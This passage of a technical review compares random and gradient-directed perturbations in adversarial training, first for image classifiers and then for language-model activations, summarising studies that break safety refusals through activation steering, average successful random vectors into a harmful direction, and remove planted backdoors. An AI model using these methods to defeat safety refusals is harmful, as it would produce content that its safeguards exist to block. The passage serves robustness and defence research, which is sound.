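The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too. Although the training attack takes one step, deciding when to reset or stop early requires a ten-step PGD attack. A developer who uses only FGSM can't detect the collapse, because every number the training produces looks better than before.

### What PGD training achieves

PGD training was slow when Mądry and colleagues introduced it. Wong and colleagues reran the 2017 code and estimated a training time of 4,966 minutes for the CIFAR-10 model. They trained with FGSM and a random start in 12 minutes, but much of the speedup came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower numerical precision. With the same improvements, seven-step PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.69% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 46.06% for the best FGSM version. PGD training took 17 minutes to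 reach 45%, while FGSM training took 6.

Single-step networks that don't collapse are truly robust. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues used a verifier to prove the FGSM-trained network correct on 96.8% of images at a perturbation budget of 0.1, and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%. Such exact checks only work for very small networks and budgets.

For larger networks, the evidence comes from attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists the following leading models. The newest entries in its tables date from 2024.

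| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The first CIFAR-10 model is about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than the undefended network in the same table, which scores 94.78%. Under attack, it still correctly classifies about 79% of the images it gets right without one. The share is 76% for the ImageNet model, at half the L-infinity budget.

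Networks trained on gradient-directed perturbations are much more robust than undefended ones, but an attacker with the gradient still does far more damage than random noise. For example, Robey and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 84% of images correctly under random noise but only 47% under PGD. This training has closed about half the gap for a small network and about four fifths for the best large ones.

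### Robustness that doesn't carry over to new images

PGD training rarely collapses at the usual budgets, but it has a slower problem called robust overfitting. The loss on attacked training images keeps falling, while accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines. The network learns to resist perturbations of the particular images it trains on. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network had a similar gap between noisy training images and noisy test images.

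*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes robust overfitting, which is gradual, from catastrophic overfitting, which is sudden. It proposes that both happen because the network forgets features shared by several classes. But a remedy for one need not help with the other. Networks trained with FGSM and GradAlign didn't collapse even after 200 epochs, yet Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training for more than 30 epochs made them slightly less robust on test images.

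A better inner attack can't fix robust overfitting, because the attack already finds effective perturbations of the training images. Developers can instead stop training when robust accuracy peaks, or average the weights. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, weight averaging raised the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 50.5%, a larger gain than the difference between most of the attacks used in training. Clean accuracy fell by three percentage points.

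### More data and larger networks

Most of the improvement since 2020 has come with more training images and larger networks. The RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 allow some comparisons. A WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, each 16 times the standard width.

| Model | Network | Training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2020 | WideResNet-34-20 | CIFAR-10 only | 56.82% |
| Gowal 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 only | 57.14% |
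| Gowal 2020 | WideResNet-28-10 | with extra images | 62.76% |
| Gowal 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | with extra images | 65.87% |
| Gowal 2021 | ResNet-18 | with generated images | 58.50% |
| Gowal 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | with generated images | 66.10% |
| Wang 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | with generated images | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | scaling study | 73.71% |

Extra images raised the accuracy of the same 2020 network by nearly nine percentage points. Without extra images, the deeper network added only 0.3 points. A small ResNet-18 trained on generated images did better than a far larger network trained on CIFAR-10 alone. One would expect this if robust overfitting is the main limit, because a larger network can't make up for missing images. Wang's 2023 entry used a better image generator and gained another 4.6 points with the same architecture, although other details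 of training may have changed too.

Larger datasets help on ImageNet too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a set of about a billion web images. The model beat the previous ImageNet records under AutoAttack by 11.4 percentage points for L-infinity budgets, 14.2 for L2 and 12.9 for L1, which sums the absolute changes. The model is not in the RobustBench table above, but if the L-infinity record it beat was close to that table's leader, its L-infinity accuracy is about 71%.

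Some of the CIFAR-10 gains may be overstated. Pan and Yao warn that the top models train on hundreds of millions of generated images, some of which may closely resemble the test images, in which case the test would partly measure memorization. Their benchmark therefore bans extra data, and no method in it scores much above 50%.

### Choosing the directions without input gradients

The gradient is a convenient way to find harmful directions, but a developer can find some of them without it. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) computes a few sensitive directions from the network's weights and activations and penalises the network's response to them. Training never differentiates with respect to the input and has no inner search.

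The method applies to networks with ReLU activations, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Let zₗ be the input to the ReLU in layer l, and let rₗ = ReLU(zₗ) − zₗ be the change the ReLU makes. For a given image, the ReLU has the same effect as multiplying by the matrix I − vvᵀ, where v is rₗ scaled to length 1. The network therefore behaves like a fixed linear map plus a correction that involves only one direction per ReLU layer. Johnson and Rim compute these directions as follows.

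1. Run the image through the network and record rₗ at each ReLU.
2. Multiply rₗ by the transposed weights of that layer and all earlier ones, skipping the ReLUs. The result is a direction in the input: W₁ᵀ W₂ᵀ … Wₗᵀ rₗ.
3. Pass rₗ forward through all later layers, again skipping the ReLUs. The result, φₗ, is a change in the network's output scores.

Step 2 resembles backpropagation, which also multiplies by transposed weights. But backpropagation starts from the loss and accounts for which ReLUs are active, while this calculation doesn't use the label.

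The test network, a small convolutional network for MNIST, has seven such directions in an input space of 784 dimensions. To see whether attacks use them, Johnson and Rim ran AutoAttack with an L2 budget equal to 10% of each image's length. It succeeded on 28.01% of images. When they removed the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the part along seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%. Removing the seven computed directions thus eliminated about two thirds of the attack's successes, although they make up less than 1% of the dimensions.

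Training uses only the output changes from step 3. For each layer, it multiplies φₗ by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the result to the network's scores, and penalises the network if its original prediction becomes less likely. An epoch took 12.7 seconds, about as long as PGD training would take with 2.8 steps. Forty-step PGD took 110.5 seconds, 8.7 times as long, and one-step training took 7.8 seconds.

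The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the L2 budget as a fraction of the image's L2 norm. The two PGD networks were trained with a budget of 0.075.

| Budget | Undefended | No input gradients | Three-step PGD | Forty-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
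| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

At a budget of 0.10, Johnson and Rim's method gains 17 percentage points over the undefended network and forty-step PGD gains 22, so their method provides about three quarters of the benefit in roughly a ninth of the training time. This is more informative than the result they emphasise, which is that their method matches three-step PGD up to a budget of 0.02 and forty-step PGD up to 0.012. Attacks at those smaller budgets have little effect even on the undefended network, which still gets 98.63% right at 0.02. The defences differ from it there by fewer than 40 images in 10,000.

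The method falls further behind as the budget grows because it computes its directions at the clean image. A long perturbation switches many ReLUs on or off, so those directions no longer describe how the network behaves at the perturbed image. FGSM has a similar weakness because it also computes its direction only at the clean image. The gap is wider under L-infinity attacks, which allow much longer perturbations. At a budget of 0.1, the method scored 70.05% and forty-step PGD scored 88.67%.

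These results suggest that training protects a network when it covers the directions in which the network is sensitive, whether or not those directions come from a gradient. The comparison with random directions supports this most directly, but it concerns attacks on a network that had already finished ordinary training. Johnson and Rim didn't train a network on random output changes of the same size, which would have tested whether the claim holds for training. They also chose their network from 25 random initialisations by validation accuracy, and they don't claim that the method works on anything harder than MNIST.

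## How do random and gradient-directed changes to a language model's activations compare?

A 2026 study compared random and gradient-directed perturbations of the same length, applied to the activations of two safety-trained language models. The gradient-directed perturbations produced harmful replies 1.6 times as often as the random ones in one model and twice as often in the other. In a linear model with that many activations per layer, a gradient-directed perturbation would have about 60 times the effect of a random one. The measured gap is probably this small because the perturbations were as long as the activation vectors themselves, and random perturbations of that length already stop the models from refusing many requests.

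### One vector at one layer

Attackers perturb activations because, unlike tokens, activations can take any value. Developers and users also use activation steering for ordinary purposes, adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs to change its tone or language, for example. This may unintentionally make the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, compared random and gradient-directed perturbations at one layer at a time. The random version draws every entry of the vector δ from a standard Gaussian. The gradient version takes the signs of the gradient of the loss on a target text, much as FGSM does for images. Both then rescale the vector to match the activation h:

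δ′ = μ(h) + σ(h) · (δ − μ(δ)) / σ(δ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a vector's entries. The attack adds δ′ to h before the model generates each token.

The rescaling removes the need to tune the attack's strength for each model and keeps the output readable. The replies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is) of 702 with rescaling and about 623,000 without it. The gap is probably because a raw Gaussian vector with 4,096 entries has a length of about 64, however short the activations are.

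Gu and colleagues ran the random attack on 12 open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. They used the language model QwQ-32B to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. They report the success rate at the most vulnerable layer (the worst-layer rate) and the rate of success at one or more layers (the any-layer rate). They ran the gradient attack on four of the models. "Instruct" models have had safety training and base models have not.

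| Model | Worst layer, random | Worst layer, gradient | Any layer, random | Any layer, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 55% | 73% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 74% | 89% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 69% | 64% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

At the worst layer, the gradient attack leads random changes by 29 and 41 percentage points on the two Instruct models, but trails them by five points on the Llama base model, which has little safety behaviour to break. With no perturbation, the base model gave unsafe replies to 49% of requests, compared with 18% for its Instruct version and 11% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

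Random perturbations also worked on larger models, raising the worst-layer rate from 11% to 33% on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and from 6% to 23% on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the most resistant of the 12 models. On three other benchmarks, one of them in Arabic, they raised the rate for the Qwen and Llama Instruct models by 5 to 29 percentage points.

### How much of the gap is chance?

The random attack's results vary widely with the seed. When Gu and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three seeds, the worst-layer rates were 42%, 56% and 65%. The gradient attack's 82% is 28 points above their average and 17 points above the highest. Its lead is therefore probably real but smaller than the 41 points in the table. The five-point deficit on the base model is well within this variation. The paper also gives the random worst-layer rate for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as 36%, 43% and 45% in different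 places.

The any-layer rate can't distinguish the two attacks because the random attack already succeeds on 89% to 99% of requests. Even a weak attack can reach a high any-layer rate. If an attack had an independent 10% chance of success at each of 32 layers, it would succeed at one or more layers on 97% of requests. In practice the layers are not independent, since an attack that fails on a request at one layer tends to fail on it at many others.

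Judging errors also accumulate over layers. The judge, QwQ-32B, agreed with human labels on 79% of replies in a test on one model. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, independently at each of 32 layers, 81% of requests would count as successful attacks even if every reply were safe. The worst-layer rate is less affected. Errors that affected both attacks equally would shrink the difference between their success rates, so they can't explain why the gradient attack succeeded more often.

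The same ceiling affects an experiment that combined random perturbations with GCG. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the any-layer rate was 14% with GCG alone, 92% with random perturbations alone, and 93% with both. GCG may therefore have contributed almost nothing to the combined rate, although Gu and colleagues present the result as evidence that the two attacks strengthen each other.

### A perturbation as long as the activation

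After the rescaling, a random vector is as long as the activation and nearly perpendicular to it, apart from any mean that the two share. If that mean is small, their sum is about 1.4 times as long as the activation and points 45 degrees away from it. Llama and Qwen models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer processes them, so the next layer receives the original activation at about 71% of its strength, plus an equal amount of noise.

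Random vectors of this size often work, as the 2015 measurements on linear image classifiers would suggest. In those measurements, random noise began to change labels when it was about as long as the image. In a linear model with 4,096 activations per layer, the √d ratio implies that a gradient-directed perturbation 1/64 as long as the activation would have the same effect.

At full length, both attacks are far outside the range where a linear approximation is reliable, and both often succeed. The gap in success rates would probably be much wider with shorter perturbations, where random vectors rarely work, but Gu and colleagues didn't measure this.

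They measured how the loss changes over shorter distances by calculating the loss of the model's original reply at many points between no perturbation and the full one, along a gradient direction and a random direction. According to their preprint, the model was Llama-3.2-3B-Base and the measurement used 20 samples. At the lowest point of the resulting surface, the slope was 0.0033 along the gradient direction and 0.0014 along the random one. The ratio is about 2.4, while √d for this model is 55.

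This measurement doesn't refute the √d ratio. The slope at the bottom of a smooth valley is close to zero in every direction, so it is a poor guide to how fast the loss rises elsewhere. The gradient was also the steepest direction for the loss on the target text, whereas the surface shows the loss on the original reply, which may be steepest in another direction.

### Which way does the gradient attack push?

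The published formula for the gradient attack appears to change the activations in the wrong direction. It adds the sign of the gradient of the loss on the target text, which is the opening of a reply that complies with the harmful request. To a first approximation, this raises the loss and makes that reply less likely, so an attacker should subtract the term instead. The paper's pseudocode also adds the gradient, but without the sign function.

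In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues replaced the compliant target with a refusal and kept the rest of the attack the same. The worst-layer rate fell from 74% to 28% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 82% to 49% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the code adds the gradient as printed, the refusal version pushes the model away from refusing and should work well. The lower rates fit subtraction better, since that would push the model towards refusing, so the error may be only in the printed formula.

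Gu and colleagues instead attribute the difference to safety training, which they think makes the loss steeper around harmful text than around refusals. The perturbations are also so large that first-order reasoning may fail in either direction. With the refusal target, the gradient attack on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did worse than random vectors (28% against 45%). A gradient helps an attacker only if its loss tracks the behaviour they want to change.

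### Random steering vectors

Random vectors did much less harm in a study that averaged over many more of them. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added a fixed random vector to the activations of every token at one layer, in both the prompt and the reply. They set its length to a multiple of the average activation length. They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, all of which every model refused without steering.

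With 1,000 random vectors applied at a layer halfway through the network, the average compliance rate was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The vectors were 0.75 times the average activation length for Llama and 0.5 times for Qwen. At 0.75 times the average length, Llama lost less than one percentage point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so a developer who checked only its ordinary abilities would see little wrong.

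The 4.6% is about a ninth of the 42% that Gu and colleagues first reported for random vectors on the same Llama model. The 42% is for the worst of 32 layers, while Korznikov and colleagues fixed the layer in advance. The baseline rates also differ, since Gu and colleagues' judge marked 18% of the unperturbed replies as unsafe. Korznikov and colleagues' judge counted incoherent replies as safe, and human checks confirmed 94% of the replies it called harmful. Vector length probably explains only part of the difference, because vectors twice as long as the average activation succeeded 18% of the time in a separate test on a single request.

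Korznikov and colleagues call these vectors random noise, but each one stays the same for every token, so its effects can build up over a reply. Noise drawn separately for each token would partly cancel out. A result for fixed random vectors may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary Gaussian noise of the same size.

They also tested directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into directions, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In the single-request test, directions for harmless concepts such as brand identity or modal verbs gave compliance rates one to four percentage points higher than random vectors did. On all 100 requests, random vectors and concept directions both averaged about 5%. Moving a model along a meaningful direction is therefore not much more dangerous than moving it along a random one, unless the direction is related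 to refusal.

Individual directions still varied a lot. The most harmful concept direction broke 35 of the 100 requests. If every direction had a 5% chance of breaking each request, the most harmful of 1,000 would break only about 13. But a direction that worked on one kind of request was often no better than average on others, so a developer couldn't find the dangerous ones by testing a few requests.

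### Turning random vectors into a directed attack

An attacker can find a harmful direction without a gradient by averaging random vectors that work. Korznikov and colleagues tried random vectors on a single request until they had 20 that broke the refusal, which usually took 100 to 500 trials. They then tested the average of those vectors on the other 99 requests. On average across models, it succeeded about four times as often as a random vector. The success rate rose from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3-7B and doubled to 50.4% on Llama-3.1-70B, but on Qwen2.5-32B the averaged vector did worse than random ones.

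A linear model shows how averaging successful vectors can help an attacker. Suppose a vector breaks the refusal when its component along some harmful direction is large enough, and 5% of random vectors succeed. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of 0.016 with the harmful direction, and the successful ones average 0.032. When the attacker averages 20 successful vectors, their harmful components add up and their other components mostly cancel. The average has a cosine of about 0.14 with the harmful direction, nine times that of a typical random vector.

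This may also explain why single vectors transfer poorly between requests while their average transfers well. Each successful vector would contain a small component that works on many requests and a much larger one that matters only for the request it was tested on. The attacker in this experiment needed only to add vectors and read the replies. Such an attacker can use random perturbations to estimate a harmful direction, so a defence tested only on single random draws could look much stronger than it is.

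### Overlap with the refusal direction

Researchers can also estimate a direction for refusal from data, using a method that Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024. They subtract the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations makes the model more likely to refuse, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse.

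In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this direction explains the harm from ordinary steering vectors. They built vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness by subtracting the activations on one answer to a question from those on the opposite answer. They measured how much each vector changed the attack success rate on JailbreakBench. The change was usually below 15 percentage points without a jailbreak prompt, but with a simple jailbreak template the vectors raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait.

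A vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect well in five of the six models. Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made attacks more successful, and vectors that pointed along it made them less successful. The latter also made a model refuse more harmless requests. To test for a causal link, Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part of each steering vector v before adding it:

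v⊥ = v − (v·r)r

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The table gives both results for a template that makes the model start its reply with a set sentence.

| Model | Variance in harm explained by overlap | Reduction in effect after removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 7B | 87% | 24% |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 17% |
| Qwen 7B | 85% | 17% |
| Qwen 14B | 91% | 16% |
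| Qwen 32B | 88% | 20% |

The overlap explains at least 85% of the variance in the five larger models, but removing it leaves 76% to 84% of the effect. Both results can hold because the overlap can predict harm well without being its main cause. Li and colleagues suggest that a vector that opposes the refusal direction may also oppose related safety directions, which remain after the removal, and that later layers may rebuild the removed component. The reported p-values imply that the prediction rests on only about nine steering vectors per model.

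*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) starts from the same incomplete repair. Its method uses optimisation to find a harmful direction rather than taking the refusal direction as given. The direction is chosen so that removing it from the steering vector preserves both the model's safety and the steering's intended effect.

Overlap with the refusal direction explains much less about random vectors, whose cosine with any fixed direction in 4,096 dimensions is usually within 0.03 of zero. Korznikov and colleagues also found cosines near zero for the concept directions that broke refusals. They conclude that such vectors interfere with how the model forms a refusal in its early and middle layers, rather than simply cancelling a refusal that has already formed. The averaging result still suggests some shared harmful component, though it need not be the refusal direction.

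### Strength and harm

Strengthening a perturbation makes it more harmful only up to a point, because the model eventually stops producing coherent text. In the single-request test, random vectors worked best on Falcon3-7B at 0.75 times the average activation length, and less well beyond that. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with vectors designed to induce a harmful change.

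Most of the models in the other experiments date from 2024 or earlier, but Cao and colleagues used the newer Qwen3.5-27B. They fine-tuned a copy of it to write insecure code, averaged the resulting change in activations over 6,000 prompts, and added this average vector to the original model's activations. The original model gave almost no harmful answers without the vector, but with it gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two safety benchmarks, even though the vector came from a coding task. Harm increased with the vector's strength at first, then declined as the replies became incoherent.

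Because of this rise and fall, a comparison at a single strength can mislead. A gradient-directed vector may do the most harm at a lower strength than a random vector does, and a test at the higher strength would then make the two look similar. Gu and colleagues report success rates at only one strength. To show how much the gradient adds, a tester would have to measure both attacks at strengths ranging from very weak to the point where the output becomes incoherent, with many random vectors at each strength.

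## Do language models trained on perturbed activations resist gradient-directed attacks?

Training on gradient-directed perturbations makes language models considerably harder to break with gradient-guided text attacks. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), refusal training alone cut the success rate of the GCG suffix attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 19.7% to 3.9%, and perturbing the model's embeddings and activations during that training cut it to 0.9%. Training on random perturbations helps against random perturbations, but its effect against gradient-directed ones has not been measured. There is little evidence about attackers who change a trained model's activations directly. All the language models in these experiments have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry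 over to much larger ones.

### Training on random directions

Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT) uses random perturbations, despite its name. Gu and colleagues built it on their random attack, which adds a Gaussian vector with the same norm as the activation vector at one layer. They collected 4,862 cases in which this attack turned a safe reply into an unsafe one, recording the prompt, the layer and both replies. They used 60% of the cases for training and kept the rest for testing.

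1. Take a training prompt and the layer at which the attack succeeded.
2. Draw a random vector, rescale it to match the activations at that layer, and add it.
3. Run the rest of the network and compute the loss on the original safe reply.
4. Update the weights to lower that loss.

Training lasts 20 steps. With a batch size of one, two batches per update and four GPUs, the model trains on between 40 and 160 examples, depending on whether each GPU processes different examples. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training took 57 seconds, compared with 54 seconds for fine-tuning on the same data without perturbations. The difference is small because the perturbations are random vectors, which require no search.

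Gu and colleagues then mix the trained weights with the original ones:

θ = λ · θ(trained) + (1 − λ) · θ(original)

Gu and colleagues choose the largest λ, up to 0.5, that keeps accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within five percentage points of the original. The table gives attack success rates before and after LAPT. The last two columns come from an earlier version of the paper and are for plain harmful requests from two benchmarks, with no perturbation.

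| Model | λ | Most vulnerable layer | Random perturbations at that layer | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Base | 0.2 | 17 → 16 | 33% → 20% | 42.9% → 42.1% | 20.2% → 20.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 9 → 7 | 60% → 28% | 21.4% → 18.3% | 19.7% → 16.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 0.3 | 27 → 14 | 44% → 25% | 24.5% → 16.9% | 43.7% → 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 14 → 19 | 36% → 13% | 7.4% → 1.9% | 62.8% → 15.7% |
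| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 0.2 | 23 → 15 | 40% → 20% | 38.8% → 33.3% | 62.0% → 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 17 → 14 | 35% → 30% | 45.5% → 44.5% | 37.1% → 33.4% |

Random perturbations became less effective on all six models. The smallest gain was on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the final model took only 10% of its weights from training. The success rate there fell from 35% to 30%, which may be chance. All of this model's success rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests a test set of about 20 prompts, so the drop would be a single prompt.

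Gains on plain harmful requests range from very large to almost none. The unsafe rate for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on HEx-PHI fell by three quarters, while the rate for Llama-3.2-3B-Base hardly changed on either benchmark. It is also unclear how much of any gain comes from the perturbations, since fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests should by itself make it safer. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same examples without perturbations, but report only how much time and memory this took.

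The most vulnerable layer moved in every model, and Gu and colleagues worry that LAPT could keep shifting the weakness to a new layer. So far the evidence for this is weak. Success rates fell across the whole network, so the new worst layer is still safer than the old one was. Some of the movement may also be noise, since Gu and colleagues put the worst layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct before LAPT at 14 in one analysis and at 19 in another.

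Gu and colleagues report no test of the LAPT models against their gradient attack, which clearly beat random vectors on two Instruct models without LAPT training. Image networks trained on weak noise scored near zero under PGD, which suggests that LAPT may not help. But LAPT's perturbations are very strong, and strong noise gave image networks some protection along the gradient. By the √d ratio, LAPT might protect a model against gradient-directed perturbations about 1/64 as long as the activation vector. There is less reason to expect it to stop the full-length perturbations they use.

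### Training against the worst direction

Latent adversarial training replaces the random vector with the most damaging one PGD can find within the budget. Casper and colleagues used an untargeted attack, which raises the loss on the correct output without aiming for any particular wrong one. They also clipped the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch, to keep the attack from producing values that would never occur in practice.

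Their study is useful here because it includes a random baseline. They compared PGD perturbations of the activations with random perturbations of the same norm, and with ordinary adversarial training on the input. For text, the input attack perturbed the embeddings. They first planted trojans in each network by poisoning its training data, then fine-tuned it on clean data with one of the three kinds of perturbation. They measured performance on clean data, on attacks not used in training, and on inputs containing the trojan triggers.

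The clearest result came from a ResNet-50 image classifier, perturbed after its last convolutional block and tested on 18 kinds of attack and eight trojans. For any given accuracy on clean images, the most robust network always came from latent adversarial training rather than random perturbations. Latent adversarial training improved the overall trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness 68% more than input-space adversarial training did, both for the unseen attacks and for trojans triggered by a pasted patch. For trojans triggered by natural features of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%.

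The advantage was much less clear on text. Casper and colleagues perturbed layer 3 of 24 in a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured. Latent adversarial training gave the best results where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced, but its overall advantage over embedding-space training was about 1%. The other two methods did better at some other points on the trade-off.

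With Llama-2-7B-chat, perturbed at layer 4 of 32, latent adversarial training removed the same trojans better than embedding-space training on one fine-tuning dataset and worse on another. In some settings, all three methods, including random perturbations, entrenched a trojan. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They also did not test gradient-directed attacks on the activations, which were outside their threat model.

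### Aiming the perturbation at a harmful reply

Sheshadri and colleagues aim the perturbation at a particular behaviour. Each training example has a harmful prompt x, a refusal c and a harmful reply r. The attacker looks for a perturbation within the budget that makes the harmful reply likely and the refusal unlikely:

minimise over δ: −log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ))

The weight update swaps the two replies:

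minimise over θ: −log P(c | x, δ) − log(1 − P(r | x, δ)) + (a term that preserves ordinary behaviour)

For Llama-3, the last term penalises changes in the model's predictions on harmless conversations. The attack perturbs activations only at the prompt's tokens, in layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate L2 budget for each layer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one.

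Llama-3-8B-Instruct was tested against six kinds of text attack. AutoPrompt and GCG both use gradients to choose tokens, while PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, and in this test it was combined with GCG.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
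|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training accounts for most of the improvement on the gradient-guided attacks, but it made the model more vulnerable to PAIR. Adding perturbations lowered every success rate that was still above zero. General ability declined slightly, with MMLU accuracy falling from 63.8% to 61.3%. The perturbed version used both embedding and activation perturbations, so the table doesn't separate their effects. The table also doesn't include a version with random perturbations, so some of the gain might come from perturbing the model in any direction.

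Perturbing activations also takes far less computation than training on text attacks. R2D2, which runs GCG during adversarial training, needed 6,558 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training. Targeted latent adversarial training needed nine times as many, and on Llama-2-7B-chat it matched or outperformed R2D2 on all but one measure.

Training with untargeted perturbations worked about as well as training with targeted ones against some attacks, but much worse against GCG and prefilling. This is probably because GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model begin a compliant reply, and prefilling supplies the beginning of one. Targeted training prepares the model for this. Untargeted perturbations push the model away from its refusal, which could lead to many other outputs, including nonsense.

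Targeted training also worked against backdoors whose trigger the developer didn't know. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with planted backdoors and scored their replies with a reward model that rates safe replies higher. With the trigger present, one model's average score was −12.9. Ordinary preference training raised it to −8.7, and adding latent perturbations raised it to 2.7, although the training never used the trigger.

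Training with latent perturbations gave weaker protection against an attacker who can change the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge, then fine-tuned them repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten text. This recovered about 75% of the lost performance in models trained without latent perturbations and 60% in models trained with them.

### Training without the refusal direction

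The perturbation in adversarial training doesn't have to come from a search. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, use the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. During training they replace each harmful prompt's component along that direction with the average for harmless prompts:

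h′ = h − (h·r)r + m

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and m is the average harmless component. (Setting the component to zero had damaged performance in early tests.) The model then has to learn to refuse without its clearest sign that a request is harmful. Yu and colleagues recompute the direction for every batch from a fresh sample of instructions, so the perturbation keeps up with the changing model.

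Yu and colleagues chose the refusal direction after studying how successful jailbreaks change a model's activations. GCG, PAIR, a genetic algorithm called AutoDAN, and a set of hand-written jailbreaks all moved the activations against this direction. When Yu and colleagues restored the component along it to its usual value for harmful prompts, most of the attacks stopped working. This is good evidence that the direction matters to all four attacks, even though their text looks very different. Training with the direction removed lowered the success rates of a range of attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, and used much less computation than earlier adversarial training methods.

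Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst-case perturbation of the activations. To support this, they compare the refusal direction with 99 random vectors of the same length for each prompt, measuring how much each one favours a compliant reply over a refusal. This is a weak test because, in 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random vectors typically has a cosine of only 0.04 with the gradient. So for a small perturbation, any direction that does 5% of the gradient's damage would usually beat all 99. A comparison with PGD on the same activations would be a much better test.

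### How latent training changes the refusal direction

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B-chat. Developers might hope it would spread refusal over many directions, so that removing one does little harm. Abbas and colleagues trained one version of the model with Casper and colleagues' untargeted method at layer 4 and another with embedding perturbations. They split the differences between activations on harmful and harmless instructions into perpendicular components, ordered by how much of the variance each explains.

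Robustness was measured by counting how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused after its refusal direction, computed at layer 14, was removed at every layer.

| Model | Variance in first component | Variance in second component | Requests still refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 5% | 20.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 44% | 5% | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

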